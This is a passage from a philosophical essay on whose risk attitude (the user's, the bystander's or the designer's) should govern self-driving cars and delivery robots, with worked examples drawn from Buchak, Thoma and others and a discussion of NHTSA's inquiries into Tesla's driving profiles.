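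Thoma argues that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs to make. The common objection that a compulsory setting would be paternalistic therefore assumes what it needs to prove, that the user has authority over the risk. Paternalism, as usually defined, also means interfering with someone for their own good, but a regulator who stops cars from passing cyclists too closely is acting to protect the cyclists.

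Bracanović makes a similar point about consent in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. A customer may use a delivery driver to get a pizza because the driver has agreed to it, but the customer cannot presume that the driver also agrees to be run over so that the customer's car avoids a truck. This example involves a death, and it is less obvious that a cyclist withholds consent to every risk of 2 in a million. Still, the cyclist has not agreed to let the passenger in each passing car decide how large the risk should be.

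Thoma mentions that another way to be neutral is to look for rules that people could accept from every reasonable point of view. That approach can include the cyclist, but it would produce a common rule, so the user's own attitude would no longer be the standard.

### The ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for personal settings. They imagine an "ethical knob" in the car that the passenger can set to altruistic, impartial or egoistic. In an accident where someone is bound to die, the car sacrifices its passengers to save others on the altruistic setting, sacrifices others to save its passengers on the egoistic setting, and minimises the number of deaths on the impartial setting.

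For cases where death is only probable, the knob moves continuously. The passenger gives their own life a weight x, between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that death and picks the lower result. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. Then

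swerve: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

stay on course: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

and the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of death were 70 per cent, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would hit the pedestrian. An impartial car would still swerve, because 50 per cent is less than 70.

The knob sets how much other people's lives count relative to the passenger's, even though the passenger seems to be choosing how to handle risk. The car weighs probabilities in the ordinary risk-neutral way. At x = 0.6 the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as the pedestrian's, so the car endangers the pedestrian unless the pedestrian's risk is more than 1.5 times the passenger's. At 0.95 the ratio is 19, and at 0.99 it is 99. At that last setting, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2 per cent chance of death.

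Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept such extreme settings. They leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow, and argue that a manufacturer whose knob permits an illegal choice should be liable along with the passenger. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. They base their legal case for allowing any selfishness on the defence of necessity, which can excuse people who harm others to escape a serious danger to themselves, if the harm is proportionate.

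That defence does not cover a passenger who is merely late. Contissa and colleagues conclude that when only people outside the car are in danger, the knob's setting should not matter and the car should minimise deaths. The cyclist's case is similar, since the passenger's life is not at stake. Even one of the most developed proposals for user control therefore gives the passenger no authority to endanger the cyclist to save time.

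Their practical argument for the knob is better. Many people might refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice them, and if self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, putting buyers off would lead to more deaths. If manufacturers chose the settings instead, competition for customers would push them towards protecting passengers. But this argument is about getting people to use safer cars, so it would not support the knob if buyers accepted impartial cars.

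### Why users might give up the choice

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that personal settings would be bad even for the people who want them. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises their example. Three people are travelling in two cars, and everyone in one car must die. If both cars minimise deaths, only the person travelling alone dies. If each car protects its own occupants, the expected number of deaths is 1.5.

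The example can be modeled as a game between two car owners, Anna and Ben. A coin toss decides which owner has a companion in the car, and a second toss decides whose car controls the outcome. An impartial car saves the larger group, and a selfish one saves its own occupants. Each cell gives the expected deaths in Anna's car, then in Ben's.

| | Ben chooses impartial | Ben chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
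| **Anna chooses impartial** | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.25 |
| **Anna chooses selfish** | 0.25, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 |

The numbers follow from the coin tosses. For example, if both choose selfish, Anna's car is safe whenever it has control. Ben's car has control half the time, and then everyone in Anna's car dies. Her car holds 1.5 people on average, so the expected number of deaths in it is half of that, or 0.75.

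Choosing the selfish setting lowers the expected deaths in Anna's car from 0.5 to 0.25 if Ben's car is impartial, and from 1 to 0.75 if his is selfish. The same is true for Ben, so both choose selfish and each car has 0.75 expected deaths, although each would have 0.5 if both chose impartial. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require one setting for all cars. Bracanović quotes their rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

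This argument is strong between people who all travel in such cars, because each gives up an advantage and gains protection in return. It is weaker for the cyclist, because someone who never travels by car has no setting to offer in exchange, and a passenger who never cycles gains nothing by agreeing to protect cyclists. Car owners acting only from self-interest could agree to treat one another impartially while still favouring themselves over everyone on foot or on a bicycle. To protect bystanders, the argument also needs a moral premise, such as the idea that rules should be acceptable to people who do not know which position they will be in.

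Gogoll and Müller's argument also concerns how much other people count, not attitudes to risk. Thoma describes choices whose outcomes do not depend on what other machines do. If a regulator makes a cautious user's car risk neutral in such a case, the user gets no benefit from other cars being risk neutral too, and so has no selfish reason to agree. The argument might therefore support stopping users from deciding how much weight their cars give other people, while still letting them choose the attitude to risk.

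Bracanović objects to a compulsory setting for a different reason. He argues that it would replace people's own moral judgement with the state's in life-and-death decisions, and that a majority vote would not make those decisions right. He also rejects selfish personal settings, and concludes that cars should have no rules for choosing between lives. But his objection is about crashes in which someone must die, and the software in a car behind a cyclist still needs a rule for deciding whether to pass or wait.

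### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla already lets drivers choose how boldly their cars drive by selecting a profile that affects things such as speed and how often the car changes lanes. The profiles are part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes but requires an attentive driver who can take over at any moment.

An earlier version of the system had a rolling-stop function that drivers could turn on in their profile settings. It let the car roll through an all-way stop junction at up to 5.6 miles an hour if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same. In early 2022, after discussions with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Tesla disabled the function through a recall. Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny*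 reports that the recall covered more than 50,000 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function.

The recall shows how much of a human driver's freedom can depend on weak enforcement. The law requires a full stop, but police cannot watch every junction. Once rolling stops were part of the cars' software, the company could remove them from the whole fleet with an update, and drivers who had enabled the function lost an option that had never been legal.

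In October 2025 Tesla introduced a driver-assistance profile called Mad Max. According to the release note reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, it drives with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile. Some drivers reported on social media that cars using it could exceed speed limits. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), NHTSA contacted Tesla for more information and said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle".

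NHTSA had already opened an investigation into FSD on 7 October with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concerned cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes, although NHTSA left room to consider other violations. On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for 33 details about each incident, including the software version. It did not ask which profile the driver had selected or mention Mad Max, so the answers may reveal little about whether bolder profiles are more dangerous.

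In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to answer a question about changes to its software. The investigation still appears to be open, and NHTSA does not seem to have published any finding on Mad Max.

NHTSA called the driver fully responsible, but that doesn't mean it accepted any driving style the car offers. The same statement made drivers responsible for obeying traffic laws, so a driver who selects Mad Max gains no permission to speed. Holding the driver responsible also depends on there being a driver. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA estimates that there are 1,000 Robotaxis and has yet to decide whether the petition merits an investigation. If the allegation is true, a passenger who only chose the destination can hardly be responsible.

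### What users can still decide

Users have a strong claim to decide how much risk they themselves bear. An assistant should normally follow its user's attitude to risk when it invests their savings or decides how early they should leave for a flight. If the user is more cautious than the designer, the designer needs a good reason to override them.

Users might also keep some choice over risks to others, within limits that someone else sets. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two designs that would allow this. In "deference with guardrails", the AI learns its user's attitude to risk but cannot adopt one that its developers consider unreasonable. In the other, the user chooses among systems whose attitudes to risk the developers have fixed. Both would give users the kind of freedom that human drivers have within the law.

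A rule to protect the cyclist would have to set a minimum for the product of w and k, because only that product matters when the chance of injury is small. Requiring the car to give the cyclist full weight (w = 1) would not be enough, since selecting a bold profile with k = ½ would have the same effect as telling the car that the cyclist mattered half as much. If the minimum for the product were 1, a passenger could make the car more cautious than a risk-neutral one but never less.

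Even then, passengers could get the car to pass the cyclist by telling it that their time was worth $300 an hour. A risk limit of 1 in a million would prevent that pass, whatever value they entered. The minimum would still be needed, because the limit alone allows some passes that do more expected harm than good. Protecting the cyclist therefore requires the limit, the minimum and some check on the value of time. With these in place, the passenger's attitude to risk affects the outcome only when a risk-neutral car would pass and a more cautious passenger would rather wait.

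## The bystanders' risk tolerance as the standard

Limits on the user's choices protect the cyclist but do not account for the cyclist's own attitude to risk. The cyclist is the one who may be injured, and it seems natural that whoever bears a risk should decide how it is weighed.

Using the bystander's risk tolerance as the standard could mean two things. The first is that the car should do what the cyclist would choose. It would then never pass, because passing gives the cyclist a small chance of injury and nothing in return. Bold and cautious cyclists alike would rather it waited, so their attitudes to risk would make no difference and every bystander would have a veto. The second is that the car should count the passenger's gain but weigh the possible injury as the cyclist would. The calculation would then use the cyclist's k, so when the delay costs the passenger $4.50, the car would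 pass a risk-neutral cyclist and wait behind one with k = 2.

### Buchak's Risk Principle

The car will rarely know the cyclist's k. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason".

In Buchak's first example, an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. People may reasonably choose either for themselves, but she thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance unless you know they would risk using heat. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, heat would be fine.

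Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, adds the example of a carpool driver who discovers that the seat belts in the back don't work. She would need everyone's permission to drive them in that car, but she could fix the belts and arrive late without asking. This holds even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to ride without belts. Buchak concludes that caution is the default, and that nobody can fault a person for choosing it on someone else's behalf.

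She contrasts this with buying ice cream for a friend whose tastes you don't know. If a slight majority of people prefer chocolate, that is reason enough to buy it. But if most people would take a gamble and a sizeable minority would refuse, the majority's preference is not reason enough to take the gamble for a stranger.

In the earlier paper, Buchak defends caution as the default by appealing to the complaints people could make afterwards. Someone who ends up in intense pain is owed a stronger justification than someone who ends up in moderate pain and could have had relief. Both are owed some justification, so she also rejects the extreme policy of considering only the worst case. But this argument comes close to restating the asymmetry it is meant to explain, and in the climate paper she admits that she doesn't know why the asymmetry exists. She relies instead on the asymmetry's fit with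 how people decide for others and what they complain about.

When people choose risks for others, they follow those people's risk tolerance less closely than the examples suggest. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020), which found little relation between what people predicted others would choose and what they chose for them. In some settings people were more cautious when choosing for others, and in some they were bolder. They may be failing to do what they should, but their behaviour gives little support to the principle that bystanders' risk tolerance should be the standard.

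### Who loses when a machine is too careful

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle accounts for the harm of exposing people to bad outcomes but not the harm of depriving them of good ones. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client reduces the chance of losing the original investment, but also the chance of getting the high returns the client wanted, so the client has grounds for complaint. Treating the loss as much more important than the missed gain is already strongly risk averse, so the principle assumes the risk aversion it recommends.

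Choosing an AI's attitude to risk has been compared to choosing between two tuberculosis tests. One test misses 10 per cent of sick people and gives false positives to 1 per cent of healthy people, while the other misses 1 per cent and gives false positives to 10 per cent. Nobody can say which test is better without deciding which mistake is worse. A developer who must pick one risk attitude for many users has to make a similar decision, and a cautious default is one possible answer.

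Thoma's survey reports another defence that Buchak has since offered. She argues that choosing for someone under risk is like dividing goods among that person's possible future selves, and that the selves who would fare worst have a special claim. Thoma points out that this would seem to justify caution even when the person's own risk attitude is known, although Buchak wants to defer to that attitude in such cases. The survey also describes a counterexample from Hecht (2021), who thinks it can be right to gamble for someone who is badly off if the gamble might lift them to a minimally decent life. The objection is therefore strong when only one person stands to gain or lose.

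It has much less force on the road. A car that is too careful takes nothing from the cyclist, who had nothing to gain from being passed. In this case, that explains the asymmetry that Buchak could not explain. The passenger loses the benefit and can certainly complain, particularly if the cyclist is in fact risk neutral and the car has waited out of a caution that neither of them feels. But that complaint is about fairness between two people, and an argument comparing one client's losses with the same client's gains doesn't settle it.

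The climate paper deals with a division of this kind. In Buchak's illustration, drastic warming has a utility of −10,000 for future people and −1,000 for present people. An industrious policy carries a 5 per cent chance of drastic warming and otherwise gives everyone 500. A precautionary policy carries a 1 per cent chance and otherwise gives everyone 0. Risk-neutral present people favour the industrious policy, at 425 against −10, and so do risk-neutral future people, at −25 against −100. For a future person with k = 2.5, the industrious policy is much worse, at about −764 against −248, and the preference switches at a k of only about 1.18.

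Nobody can ask future people about their attitudes to risk, so Buchak assumes that they are as cautious as is reasonable. She argues that their preferences must count at least as much as present people's, though not as a veto, because future people are at least as numerous and have more to lose. With k = 2.5, their margin of 516 outweighs the present people's 435. There is one cyclist and one passenger, and the cyclist has far more to lose, so the same reasoning would require the car to treat the cyclist as cautious and weigh the two people's interests equally.

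Some philosophers extend the argument about future people to claim that preventing human extinction is less desirable because continued survival carries great risks for those who would live. Mogensen raises objections to this argument in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. The difficulty he discusses arises because survival could bring future people great benefits as well as harms, whereas a close pass offers a cyclist no such benefits.

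Extra caution can also hurt bystanders. A delivery robot that stops on a narrow pavement may force a wheelchair user into the road. Every option the robot has then endangers a bystander, so telling it to be cautious doesn't settle what it should do.

### How cautious is "within reason"?

The principle needs an upper bound on caution, because otherwise a bystander who could not bear any risk would bring traffic to a halt. Buchak's clearest cases leave that bound very high. She imagines a choice between law school, with a 99 per cent chance of a career worth 1, and music school, with some chance of a career worth 10. She considers it unreasonable to choose law if the chance of success in music is 98 per cent, and unreasonable to choose music if it is 0.1 per cent. Under the rule r(q) = q^k, the first judgement rules out only values of k above about 227, and the second only values below about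 a third. At k = 227, the $3 of expected harm to the cyclist would count as about $680, and a car whose passenger's time was worth $20 an hour would wait behind the bicycle for about 34 hours.

Buchak's own guess is far lower. She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is not unreasonable, but is close to the limit. That ratio corresponds to a k of about 2.5, so the harm would count as $7.50 and the car would wait up to 22.5 minutes. She calls these numbers very speculative. The ratio roughly matches one that Nord (1993) found when people weighed the interests of the worst off against those of the best off in a choice about health care. As Buchak notes in the earlier paper, most of Nord's subjects were less cautious than this ratio implies about risks to themselves. His finding is therefore better evidence of how people think benefits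 should be shared than of how much personal caution is reasonable.

Even if the five-to-one ratio is right, it fixes only the middle of the curve. The weight given to a chance of 2 in a million depends on the curve's slope near certainty. A risk-averse curve that gives the worse half five times the weight of the better half can multiply a tiny expected harm by as little as 1.67, but it can also multiply it by 100. A bound meant for machines near bystanders would have to constrain the weight on very small probabilities directly.

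Buchak considers inferring a person's risk attitude from what is typical of their age, gender, nationality or class. She is unsure whether this is justified, and says that the principle allows it only to the extent that it amounts to knowledge of the person. One problem is that, if young men are bolder on average, a robot using such data on a pavement would take more risks with every young man, including the cautious ones. A robot without such data has to fall back on the default. In most encounters, "the bystander's attitude" will therefore be a figure that a designer or regulator has chosen for bystanders in general.

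### Five pedestrians

Groups raise a further problem because their members differ in risk tolerance. Suppose a delivery robot can go through a group of five pedestrians or take a detour that costs its customer an 18-minute delay, valued at $6. Going through gives each pedestrian a 0.4-in-a-million chance of a $1.5 million injury, so the expected harm is $0.60 per pedestrian and $3 in total. Assume the robot has the pedestrians' exponents, which are ½, 1, 1½, 2½ and 6.

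| Attitude used | Harm counts as | Longest delay accepted | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral (k = 1) | $3.00 | 9 minutes | go through |
| Median (k = 1½) | $4.50 | 13.5 minutes | go through |
| Each person's own | $6.90 | 20.7 minutes | detour |
| Highest within Buchak's bound (k = 2½) | $7.50 | 22.5 minutes | detour |
| Highest (k = 6) | $18.00 | 54 minutes | detour |

Using the highest exponent applies the most cautious person's risk attitude to everyone. The boldest pedestrian values their own risk at 30 cents, but the robot counts it as $3.60 because a more cautious stranger is standing nearby. A larger crowd is more likely to include someone extreme, and anyone can get more protection by exaggerating their caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues take Buchak to favour this rule, limited to reasonable attitudes. She is more guarded in the climate paper, where she says that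 there is something to be said for the rule but that it may be too cautious, since it ignores the preferences of everyone less cautious.

The median is much harder to manipulate, and it would not change if the most cautious pedestrian claimed a k of 60. But it also ignores that pedestrian when they are sincere, which is what Buchak warns against in the contrast with ice cream. Thoma's survey mentions a related proposal by Scharding (2021), who thinks it unworkable to honour each individual's attitude and would instead allow public risks that are acceptable under the population's average attitude. The mean exponent in this group is 2.3, which gives $6.90, the same as using each person's own. The two rules agree only because the five share the risk equally. If the most cautious pedestrian bore all of it, the risk would count as $18 under their own attitude but still $6.90 under the average.

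Using each person's own attitude is the only rule in the table that counts the same injury differently depending on who suffers it, even though it looks like the most respectful rule. The most cautious pedestrian's risk counts twelve times as much as the boldest's, so a robot that must pass near one of them will pass near the boldest. The limit on reasonable caution can also change the robot's route under this rule. If the robot treats the exponent of 6 as 2½, the total falls to $4.80 and the robot goes through the group after all.

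Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, sets two requirements for blending attitudes like these five into one for the group. A society should become more risk averse when its members do, and it should prefer one risky prospect to another when everybody does. Hayashi proves that, among people who rank riskless outcomes the same way, both requirements can hold only if the society's ranking of risky prospects is always identical to one individual's. A true compromise between attitudes must therefore break one of the two requirements.

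Buchak's earlier paper reaches groups by another route. Citizens choose policies from behind a veil of ignorance, where each has an equal chance of being anyone, and all of them have the default cautious attitude. They end up giving extra weight to whoever is worse off. Buchak applies this only to outcomes that are certain, but one can extend it to the car by treating "which person am I?" and "is there an injury?" as a single lottery. If G is the passenger's gain, passing then scores

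REU(pass) ≈ G × (½)^k − 1.5k

The expected harm is $1.50 instead of $3 because the chooser has only a half chance of being the cyclist. With k = 1, the car passes when G is above $3, as before. With k = 2.5, it passes only when G is above about $21, or 64 minutes' delay. The veil magnifies the harm and also shrinks the gain, because only one of the two people receives the gain.

Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Buchak's veil leads to a rule for risky choices that sometimes recommends what every rational person affected would reject, and sometimes guarantees a worse distribution. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, disputes an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

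### When everyone prefers the worse outcome

Simon Blessenohl's *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020) presents the best-known problem with respecting people's different risk attitudes at once. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), a reply by Pietro Cibinel, states the problem as a dilemma: it seems we must sometimes choose either an act that everyone likes less than an alternative or an act that is sure to turn out worse than another.

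This can happen with one robot and two pedestrians, Mara, who has k = 2½, and Tom, who has k = ½. The robot must pass on either Mara's side or Tom's. The person on that side faces a 1 in a million chance that the robot will slip and cause a $1.5 million injury. The other person has to step aside, which costs $1.10 for Mara or $1.00 for Tom.

| | Robot slips | Robot does not slip |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on Tom's side** | Tom loses $1.5 million, Mara $1.10 | Tom loses nothing, Mara $1.10 |
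| **Passes on Mara's side** | Mara loses $1.5 million, Tom $1.00 | Mara loses nothing, Tom $1.00 |

The risk has an expected harm of $1.50, which Mara counts as $3.75 and Tom as $0.75. Stepping aside would cost Mara $1.10, so she prefers that to taking the risk. It would cost Tom $1.00, so he prefers to take the risk. Both therefore want the robot to pass on Tom's side, so that he takes the risk and she steps aside. But whether or not the robot slips, their combined loss would be ten cents lower if it passed on Mara's side, which is better for anyone who cares how much people lose but not who loses it.

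The first principle is *ex ante* Pareto, which says that if everyone affected prefers one option before the outcome is known, nobody should impose the other. The second, statewise dominance, says that an option with at least as good an outcome in every possible case is at least as good overall. *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) defends *ex ante* Pareto only where everyone has the same evidence and rational preferences. This restriction matters for robots because pedestrians may badly misjudge how dangerous robots are. But the two principles still conflict in Mara and Tom's case, where neither person is mistaken.

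One response is to apply the same k to everyone instead of deferring to individual attitudes. Thoma's survey describes a result by Nissan-Rozen and Fiat (2021) that offers some support for this, provided the single attitude is risk neutral or risk averse. With one k for both pedestrians, the robot passes on Mara's side and saves the ten cents, but this overrides what both of them want.

How serious a drawback that is depends on whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake, as the client whose retirement savings were gambled might. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces. Handing the shopper the one on the right wouldn't wrong them, even though the habit is their own. If k is merely a person's way of pursuing their ends, disregarding it may not wrong them either. Mara's dislike of being put in danger seems more like a value than a shopping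 habit, though Thoma regards the general question as open.

Another response, Cibinel's 2022 reply, keeps the deference but denies that equal losses must be equally bad. It considers the complaints people could make if the robot injured them. Tom preferred the risk to stepping aside, whereas Mara would have paid to avoid hers. Her complaint looks stronger, so the two injuries may not be equally bad.

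Cibinel's later paper identifies a problem with respecting people's attitudes to risk. Two patients have the same illness. One medicine will completely cure one of them and do nothing for the other, with an equal chance of curing either. A second medicine will half cure both. Respecting the patients' attitudes means choosing the first medicine if both like risk and the second if both dislike it. The possible outcomes are the same in each case, so their ranking must depend on something besides how well off people are. Cibinel proves that any theory of this kind either fails to respect the value of welfare in at least one important sense, or gives some people's welfare priority because of their attitudes to risk even in choices that involve no risk. Under a theory with the second problem, a robot handing out water bottles might have to favour Mara over Tom because she is more averse to risk.

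Cibinel reports that Mogensen instead concludes that the motive for respecting people's preferences about risk doesn't fit with judging acts only by their consequences. Someone who defers to Mara and Tom out of respect for them may accept this conclusion and the loss of ten cents. That seems reasonable when the sure loss is so small, but it would be harder to accept if passing on Tom's side were sure to cost much more.

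The dilemma arises for a machine only if it knows how the people around it differ in risk tolerance. Under the Risk Principle, a robot that knew nothing about Mara and Tom would treat them both as very cautious and pass on Mara's side, though both would have preferred otherwise.

### What a pedestrian can be said to agree to

Buchak leaves open whether knowing someone's preferences is enough to permit a risk to them or whether their consent is needed. The carpool case suggests that consent matters separately. Suppose the broken belts add a 1 in a million chance of serious injury for each passenger, an expected harm of $1.50, and fixing them would make each passenger 15 minutes late, at a cost of $5. Even at k = 2.5, the harm counts as only $3.75, less than the cost of the delay, so under the Risk Principle the driver should set off. She would still seem to need the passengers' permission,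 and if she does, a cautious risk attitude can't be the reason.

*Actual consent* is agreement given in words or by some recognised sign, by a person who knows roughly what the risk is. Workers who share a warehouse with robots could give it after a briefing, if they were free to refuse. Pedestrians on a public pavement almost never give it. A robot could stop and ask them, but one refusal in a crowd would prevent it from going ahead, and most people could not judge what a 0.4-in-a-million risk meant for them.

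*Tacit consent* is agreement shown by conduct. For example, staying silent when a chair asks for objections counts as consent because those present know what silence means and can easily speak up. A pedestrian who keeps walking as a robot approaches may not have seen it, and may have no other way to get to work, so walking on doesn't show that they accept the risk. The case for tacit consent is stronger when someone walks into a clearly marked test area despite having an equally convenient route, or steps up to a moving robot to film it. Even these people agree at most to the risks they could expect, not to those of a riskier setting that a customer has chosen without their knowledge.

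*Hypothetical consent* is what a person would agree to if asked. Nobody has actually agreed to anything, but it may show that a risk is one the person could accept. The answer depends on what the person is asked to accept. Any of the five pedestrians would refuse a single pass that brings them no benefit, but they might accept a rule for all delivery robots, including those that bring their own orders. Suppose every delivery involves one pass through a group of five, so that each person is exposed to an average of five passes for every delivery they receive. Those five passes carry an expected harm of $3. Someone with exponent k would then let robots go through a group whenever the detour would cost more than $3 × k. The risk-neutral pedestrian would agree at $3 and the most cautious at $18, while a person who never orders anything would not agree however much the detour cost.

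A rule that all five customers would accept is therefore the one the most cautious customer would accept, which brings back the highest exponent and its problems. Restricting the question to reasonable people again requires saying who is reasonable. Buchak notes that a smaller group can decide for a larger one if the larger group has authorised it, as voters authorise officials. Pedestrians have not authorised the robot's customer to decide for them, though they may have given some authority to the city that lets the robot onto the pavement.

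## Designers and regulators who decide for many machines at once

A city that licenses delivery robots decides how every robot on its pavements may behave, and the company that writes their software decides for every robot that runs it. Thoma's Moral Proxy Problem is the question of whether a machine should be a proxy for people like these or for its individual user. Thoma argues that when a choice involves risk, the answer matters for more than assigning blame afterwards, because a choice that is right for one car may not be right for a thousand cars in the same position.

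### One rescue and a hundred rescues

In Thoma's first case, an automated rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. All lives count equally, and nothing else distinguishes the accidents.

A risk-neutral centre picks the second accident, because the expected number of people saved there is 1.5. Thoma thinks many people would pick the first, even with time to reflect, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral. Under Buchak's rule, anyone with k above about 1.6 would pick the first.

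Now suppose a designer has to settle 100 of these choices at once, with the same answer each time and independent outcomes. Always going to the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds at most 33 times. The chance of that is

P(at most 33 successes in 100) ≈ 0.0004

Thoma puts this chance below 0.5 per cent, but it is much smaller, about 1 in 2,300. A designer who insists on the safe option gives up 50 lives on average to avoid that risk. Thoma considers this unreasonably cautious, which seems right.

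The result depends on the size of the advantage as well as the number of choices. Thoma also describes a version where the chance of saving three people is only 34 per cent. Choosing the second accident still saves more lives on average, 1.02 compared with 1, but over 100 choices it has about a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer people than choosing the first. That chance falls below 1 per cent only after about 27,000 choices. A designer who expects a few hundred such emergencies could reasonably stay cautious.

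### Changing lanes

In Thoma's other case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. A car with two people in it is coming up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

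| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in one choice | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Expected deaths in 100,000 choices | 300 | 200 |
| Chance of fewer than 250 deaths | about 0.14% | more than 99% |
| Chance of more than 250 deaths | more than 99% | about 0.7% |

Thoma puts the chance that staying in lane would cause fewer than 250 deaths at under 0.1 per cent. The binomial distribution gives about 0.14 per cent, but the difference does not affect the argument. If one fleet always stayed in lane and another always changed lanes, the chance that the second would kill more people would be about 1 in 11,000.

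Thoma expects many drivers to stay in lane to rule out killing two people, and treats this as risk aversion. This example is less convincing than the rescue. Under the rule r(q) = q^k, when both probabilities are tiny, k multiplies both expected harms by the same amount, so changing lanes remains better by three to two. Only someone with k above about 480 would stay in lane. Drivers who stay may be giving extra weight to very small probabilities, or they may dislike steering into the path of people who were safe. Thoma stipulates that the options don't differ in any other morally important way, but people's intuitions may not reflect that.

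Thoma concludes that people who control enough machines should make each one risk neutral. A cautious driver and a risk-neutral designer need not disagree, because the driver may face a given risky choice once in a lifetime while the designer faces it 100,000 times. Thoma adds that individuals who take the same risk very often may also have reason to be neutral about it.

Both answers to the Moral Proxy Problem have drawbacks. Machines that copy their users' caution will almost certainly cause more deaths in total. Risk-neutral machines reduce users' freedom, and will sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain. In a shorter article on the same problem, Thoma doubts that one answer suits every context.

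The user's attitude to risk has a weak claim to govern the decision when everyone at risk is a stranger to the user, as in both of these cases. The stronger objections to the designer's perspective concern what happens when many machines make the same mistake, who receives the gains, and what the designer wants.

### Shared mistakes

Thoma assumes that the outcomes of the repeated choices are independent. But cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake. For example, there might be a 5 per cent chance that a flaw makes every car in the fleet misjudge how fast traffic is approaching from behind.

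| | Stay in lane | Change lanes, no flaw (95% chance) | Change lanes, flaw (5% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal crash per choice | 0.3% | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths in 100,000 choices | 300 | 100 | 2,100 |

The overall chance of a fatal crash in any one lane change is still

0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1.05% = 0.1%

Nothing has changed for a single car, and the expected total for the fleet is still 200 deaths. But there is now a 5 per cent chance of about 2,100 deaths, and repetition does not reduce that chance. Over a million choices, changing lanes would still have a 5 per cent chance of killing about 21,000 people, when staying in lane would have killed about 3,000.

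The designer's attitude to risk therefore matters again. Under Buchak's rule, always changing lanes counts as 100 + 2,000 × (1 − 0.95^k) deaths, which exceeds the 300 for staying in lane once k is above about 2.05. A designer with k = 2.5, roughly the most caution that Buchak considers reasonable, would keep the cars in lane. Thoma's argument shows that designers should be neutral about risks that are independent from car to car, but it doesn't extend to errors that all the cars share.

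Shared errors do have one advantage over bad luck, because designers can discover them. Suppose the company monitors the first 1,000 lane changes and has its cars go back to staying in lane if four or more end in fatal crashes. This rule would catch the flaw about 99 per cent of the time and would stop a sound system only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Expected deaths over 100,000 choices would fall from 200 to about 112. If the flaw existed, though, about 21 people would probably die in the trial, so a responsible company would look for it in simulations and on closed tracks first.

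Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that fast, numerous and correlated systems have already disrupted some markets unpredictably. They give the example of flash crashes, which are sudden collapses in prices, in markets dominated by high-frequency trading. Testing trading agents one at a time would not reveal this danger, because it arises from many of them reacting to one another.

### Who receives the gains

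Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that many people would refuse a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would accept 100 of them. The average gain is $125 a flip (half the figure they give), and the chance of losing money over 100 flips is about 7 per cent. Those odds are reassuring for one person who takes all the flips. But if 100 people take one each, about 50 of them lose $750, and the others' winnings don't offset their losses.

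A designer who adds up results across a fleet can find a net gain even when the gains and losses go to different people. Suppose cars pass cyclists a million times, each time saving their passengers a delay worth $4.50, or $4.5 million in total. At a risk of 2 in a million per pass, about two cyclists suffer serious injuries, at a total cost of $3 million. The net gain is $1.5 million, but none of it goes to the cyclists. The company could collect $3 from each passenger to compensate them, and every passenger would still be $1.50 better off. Unless it does so, the cyclists bear the cost of the injuries.

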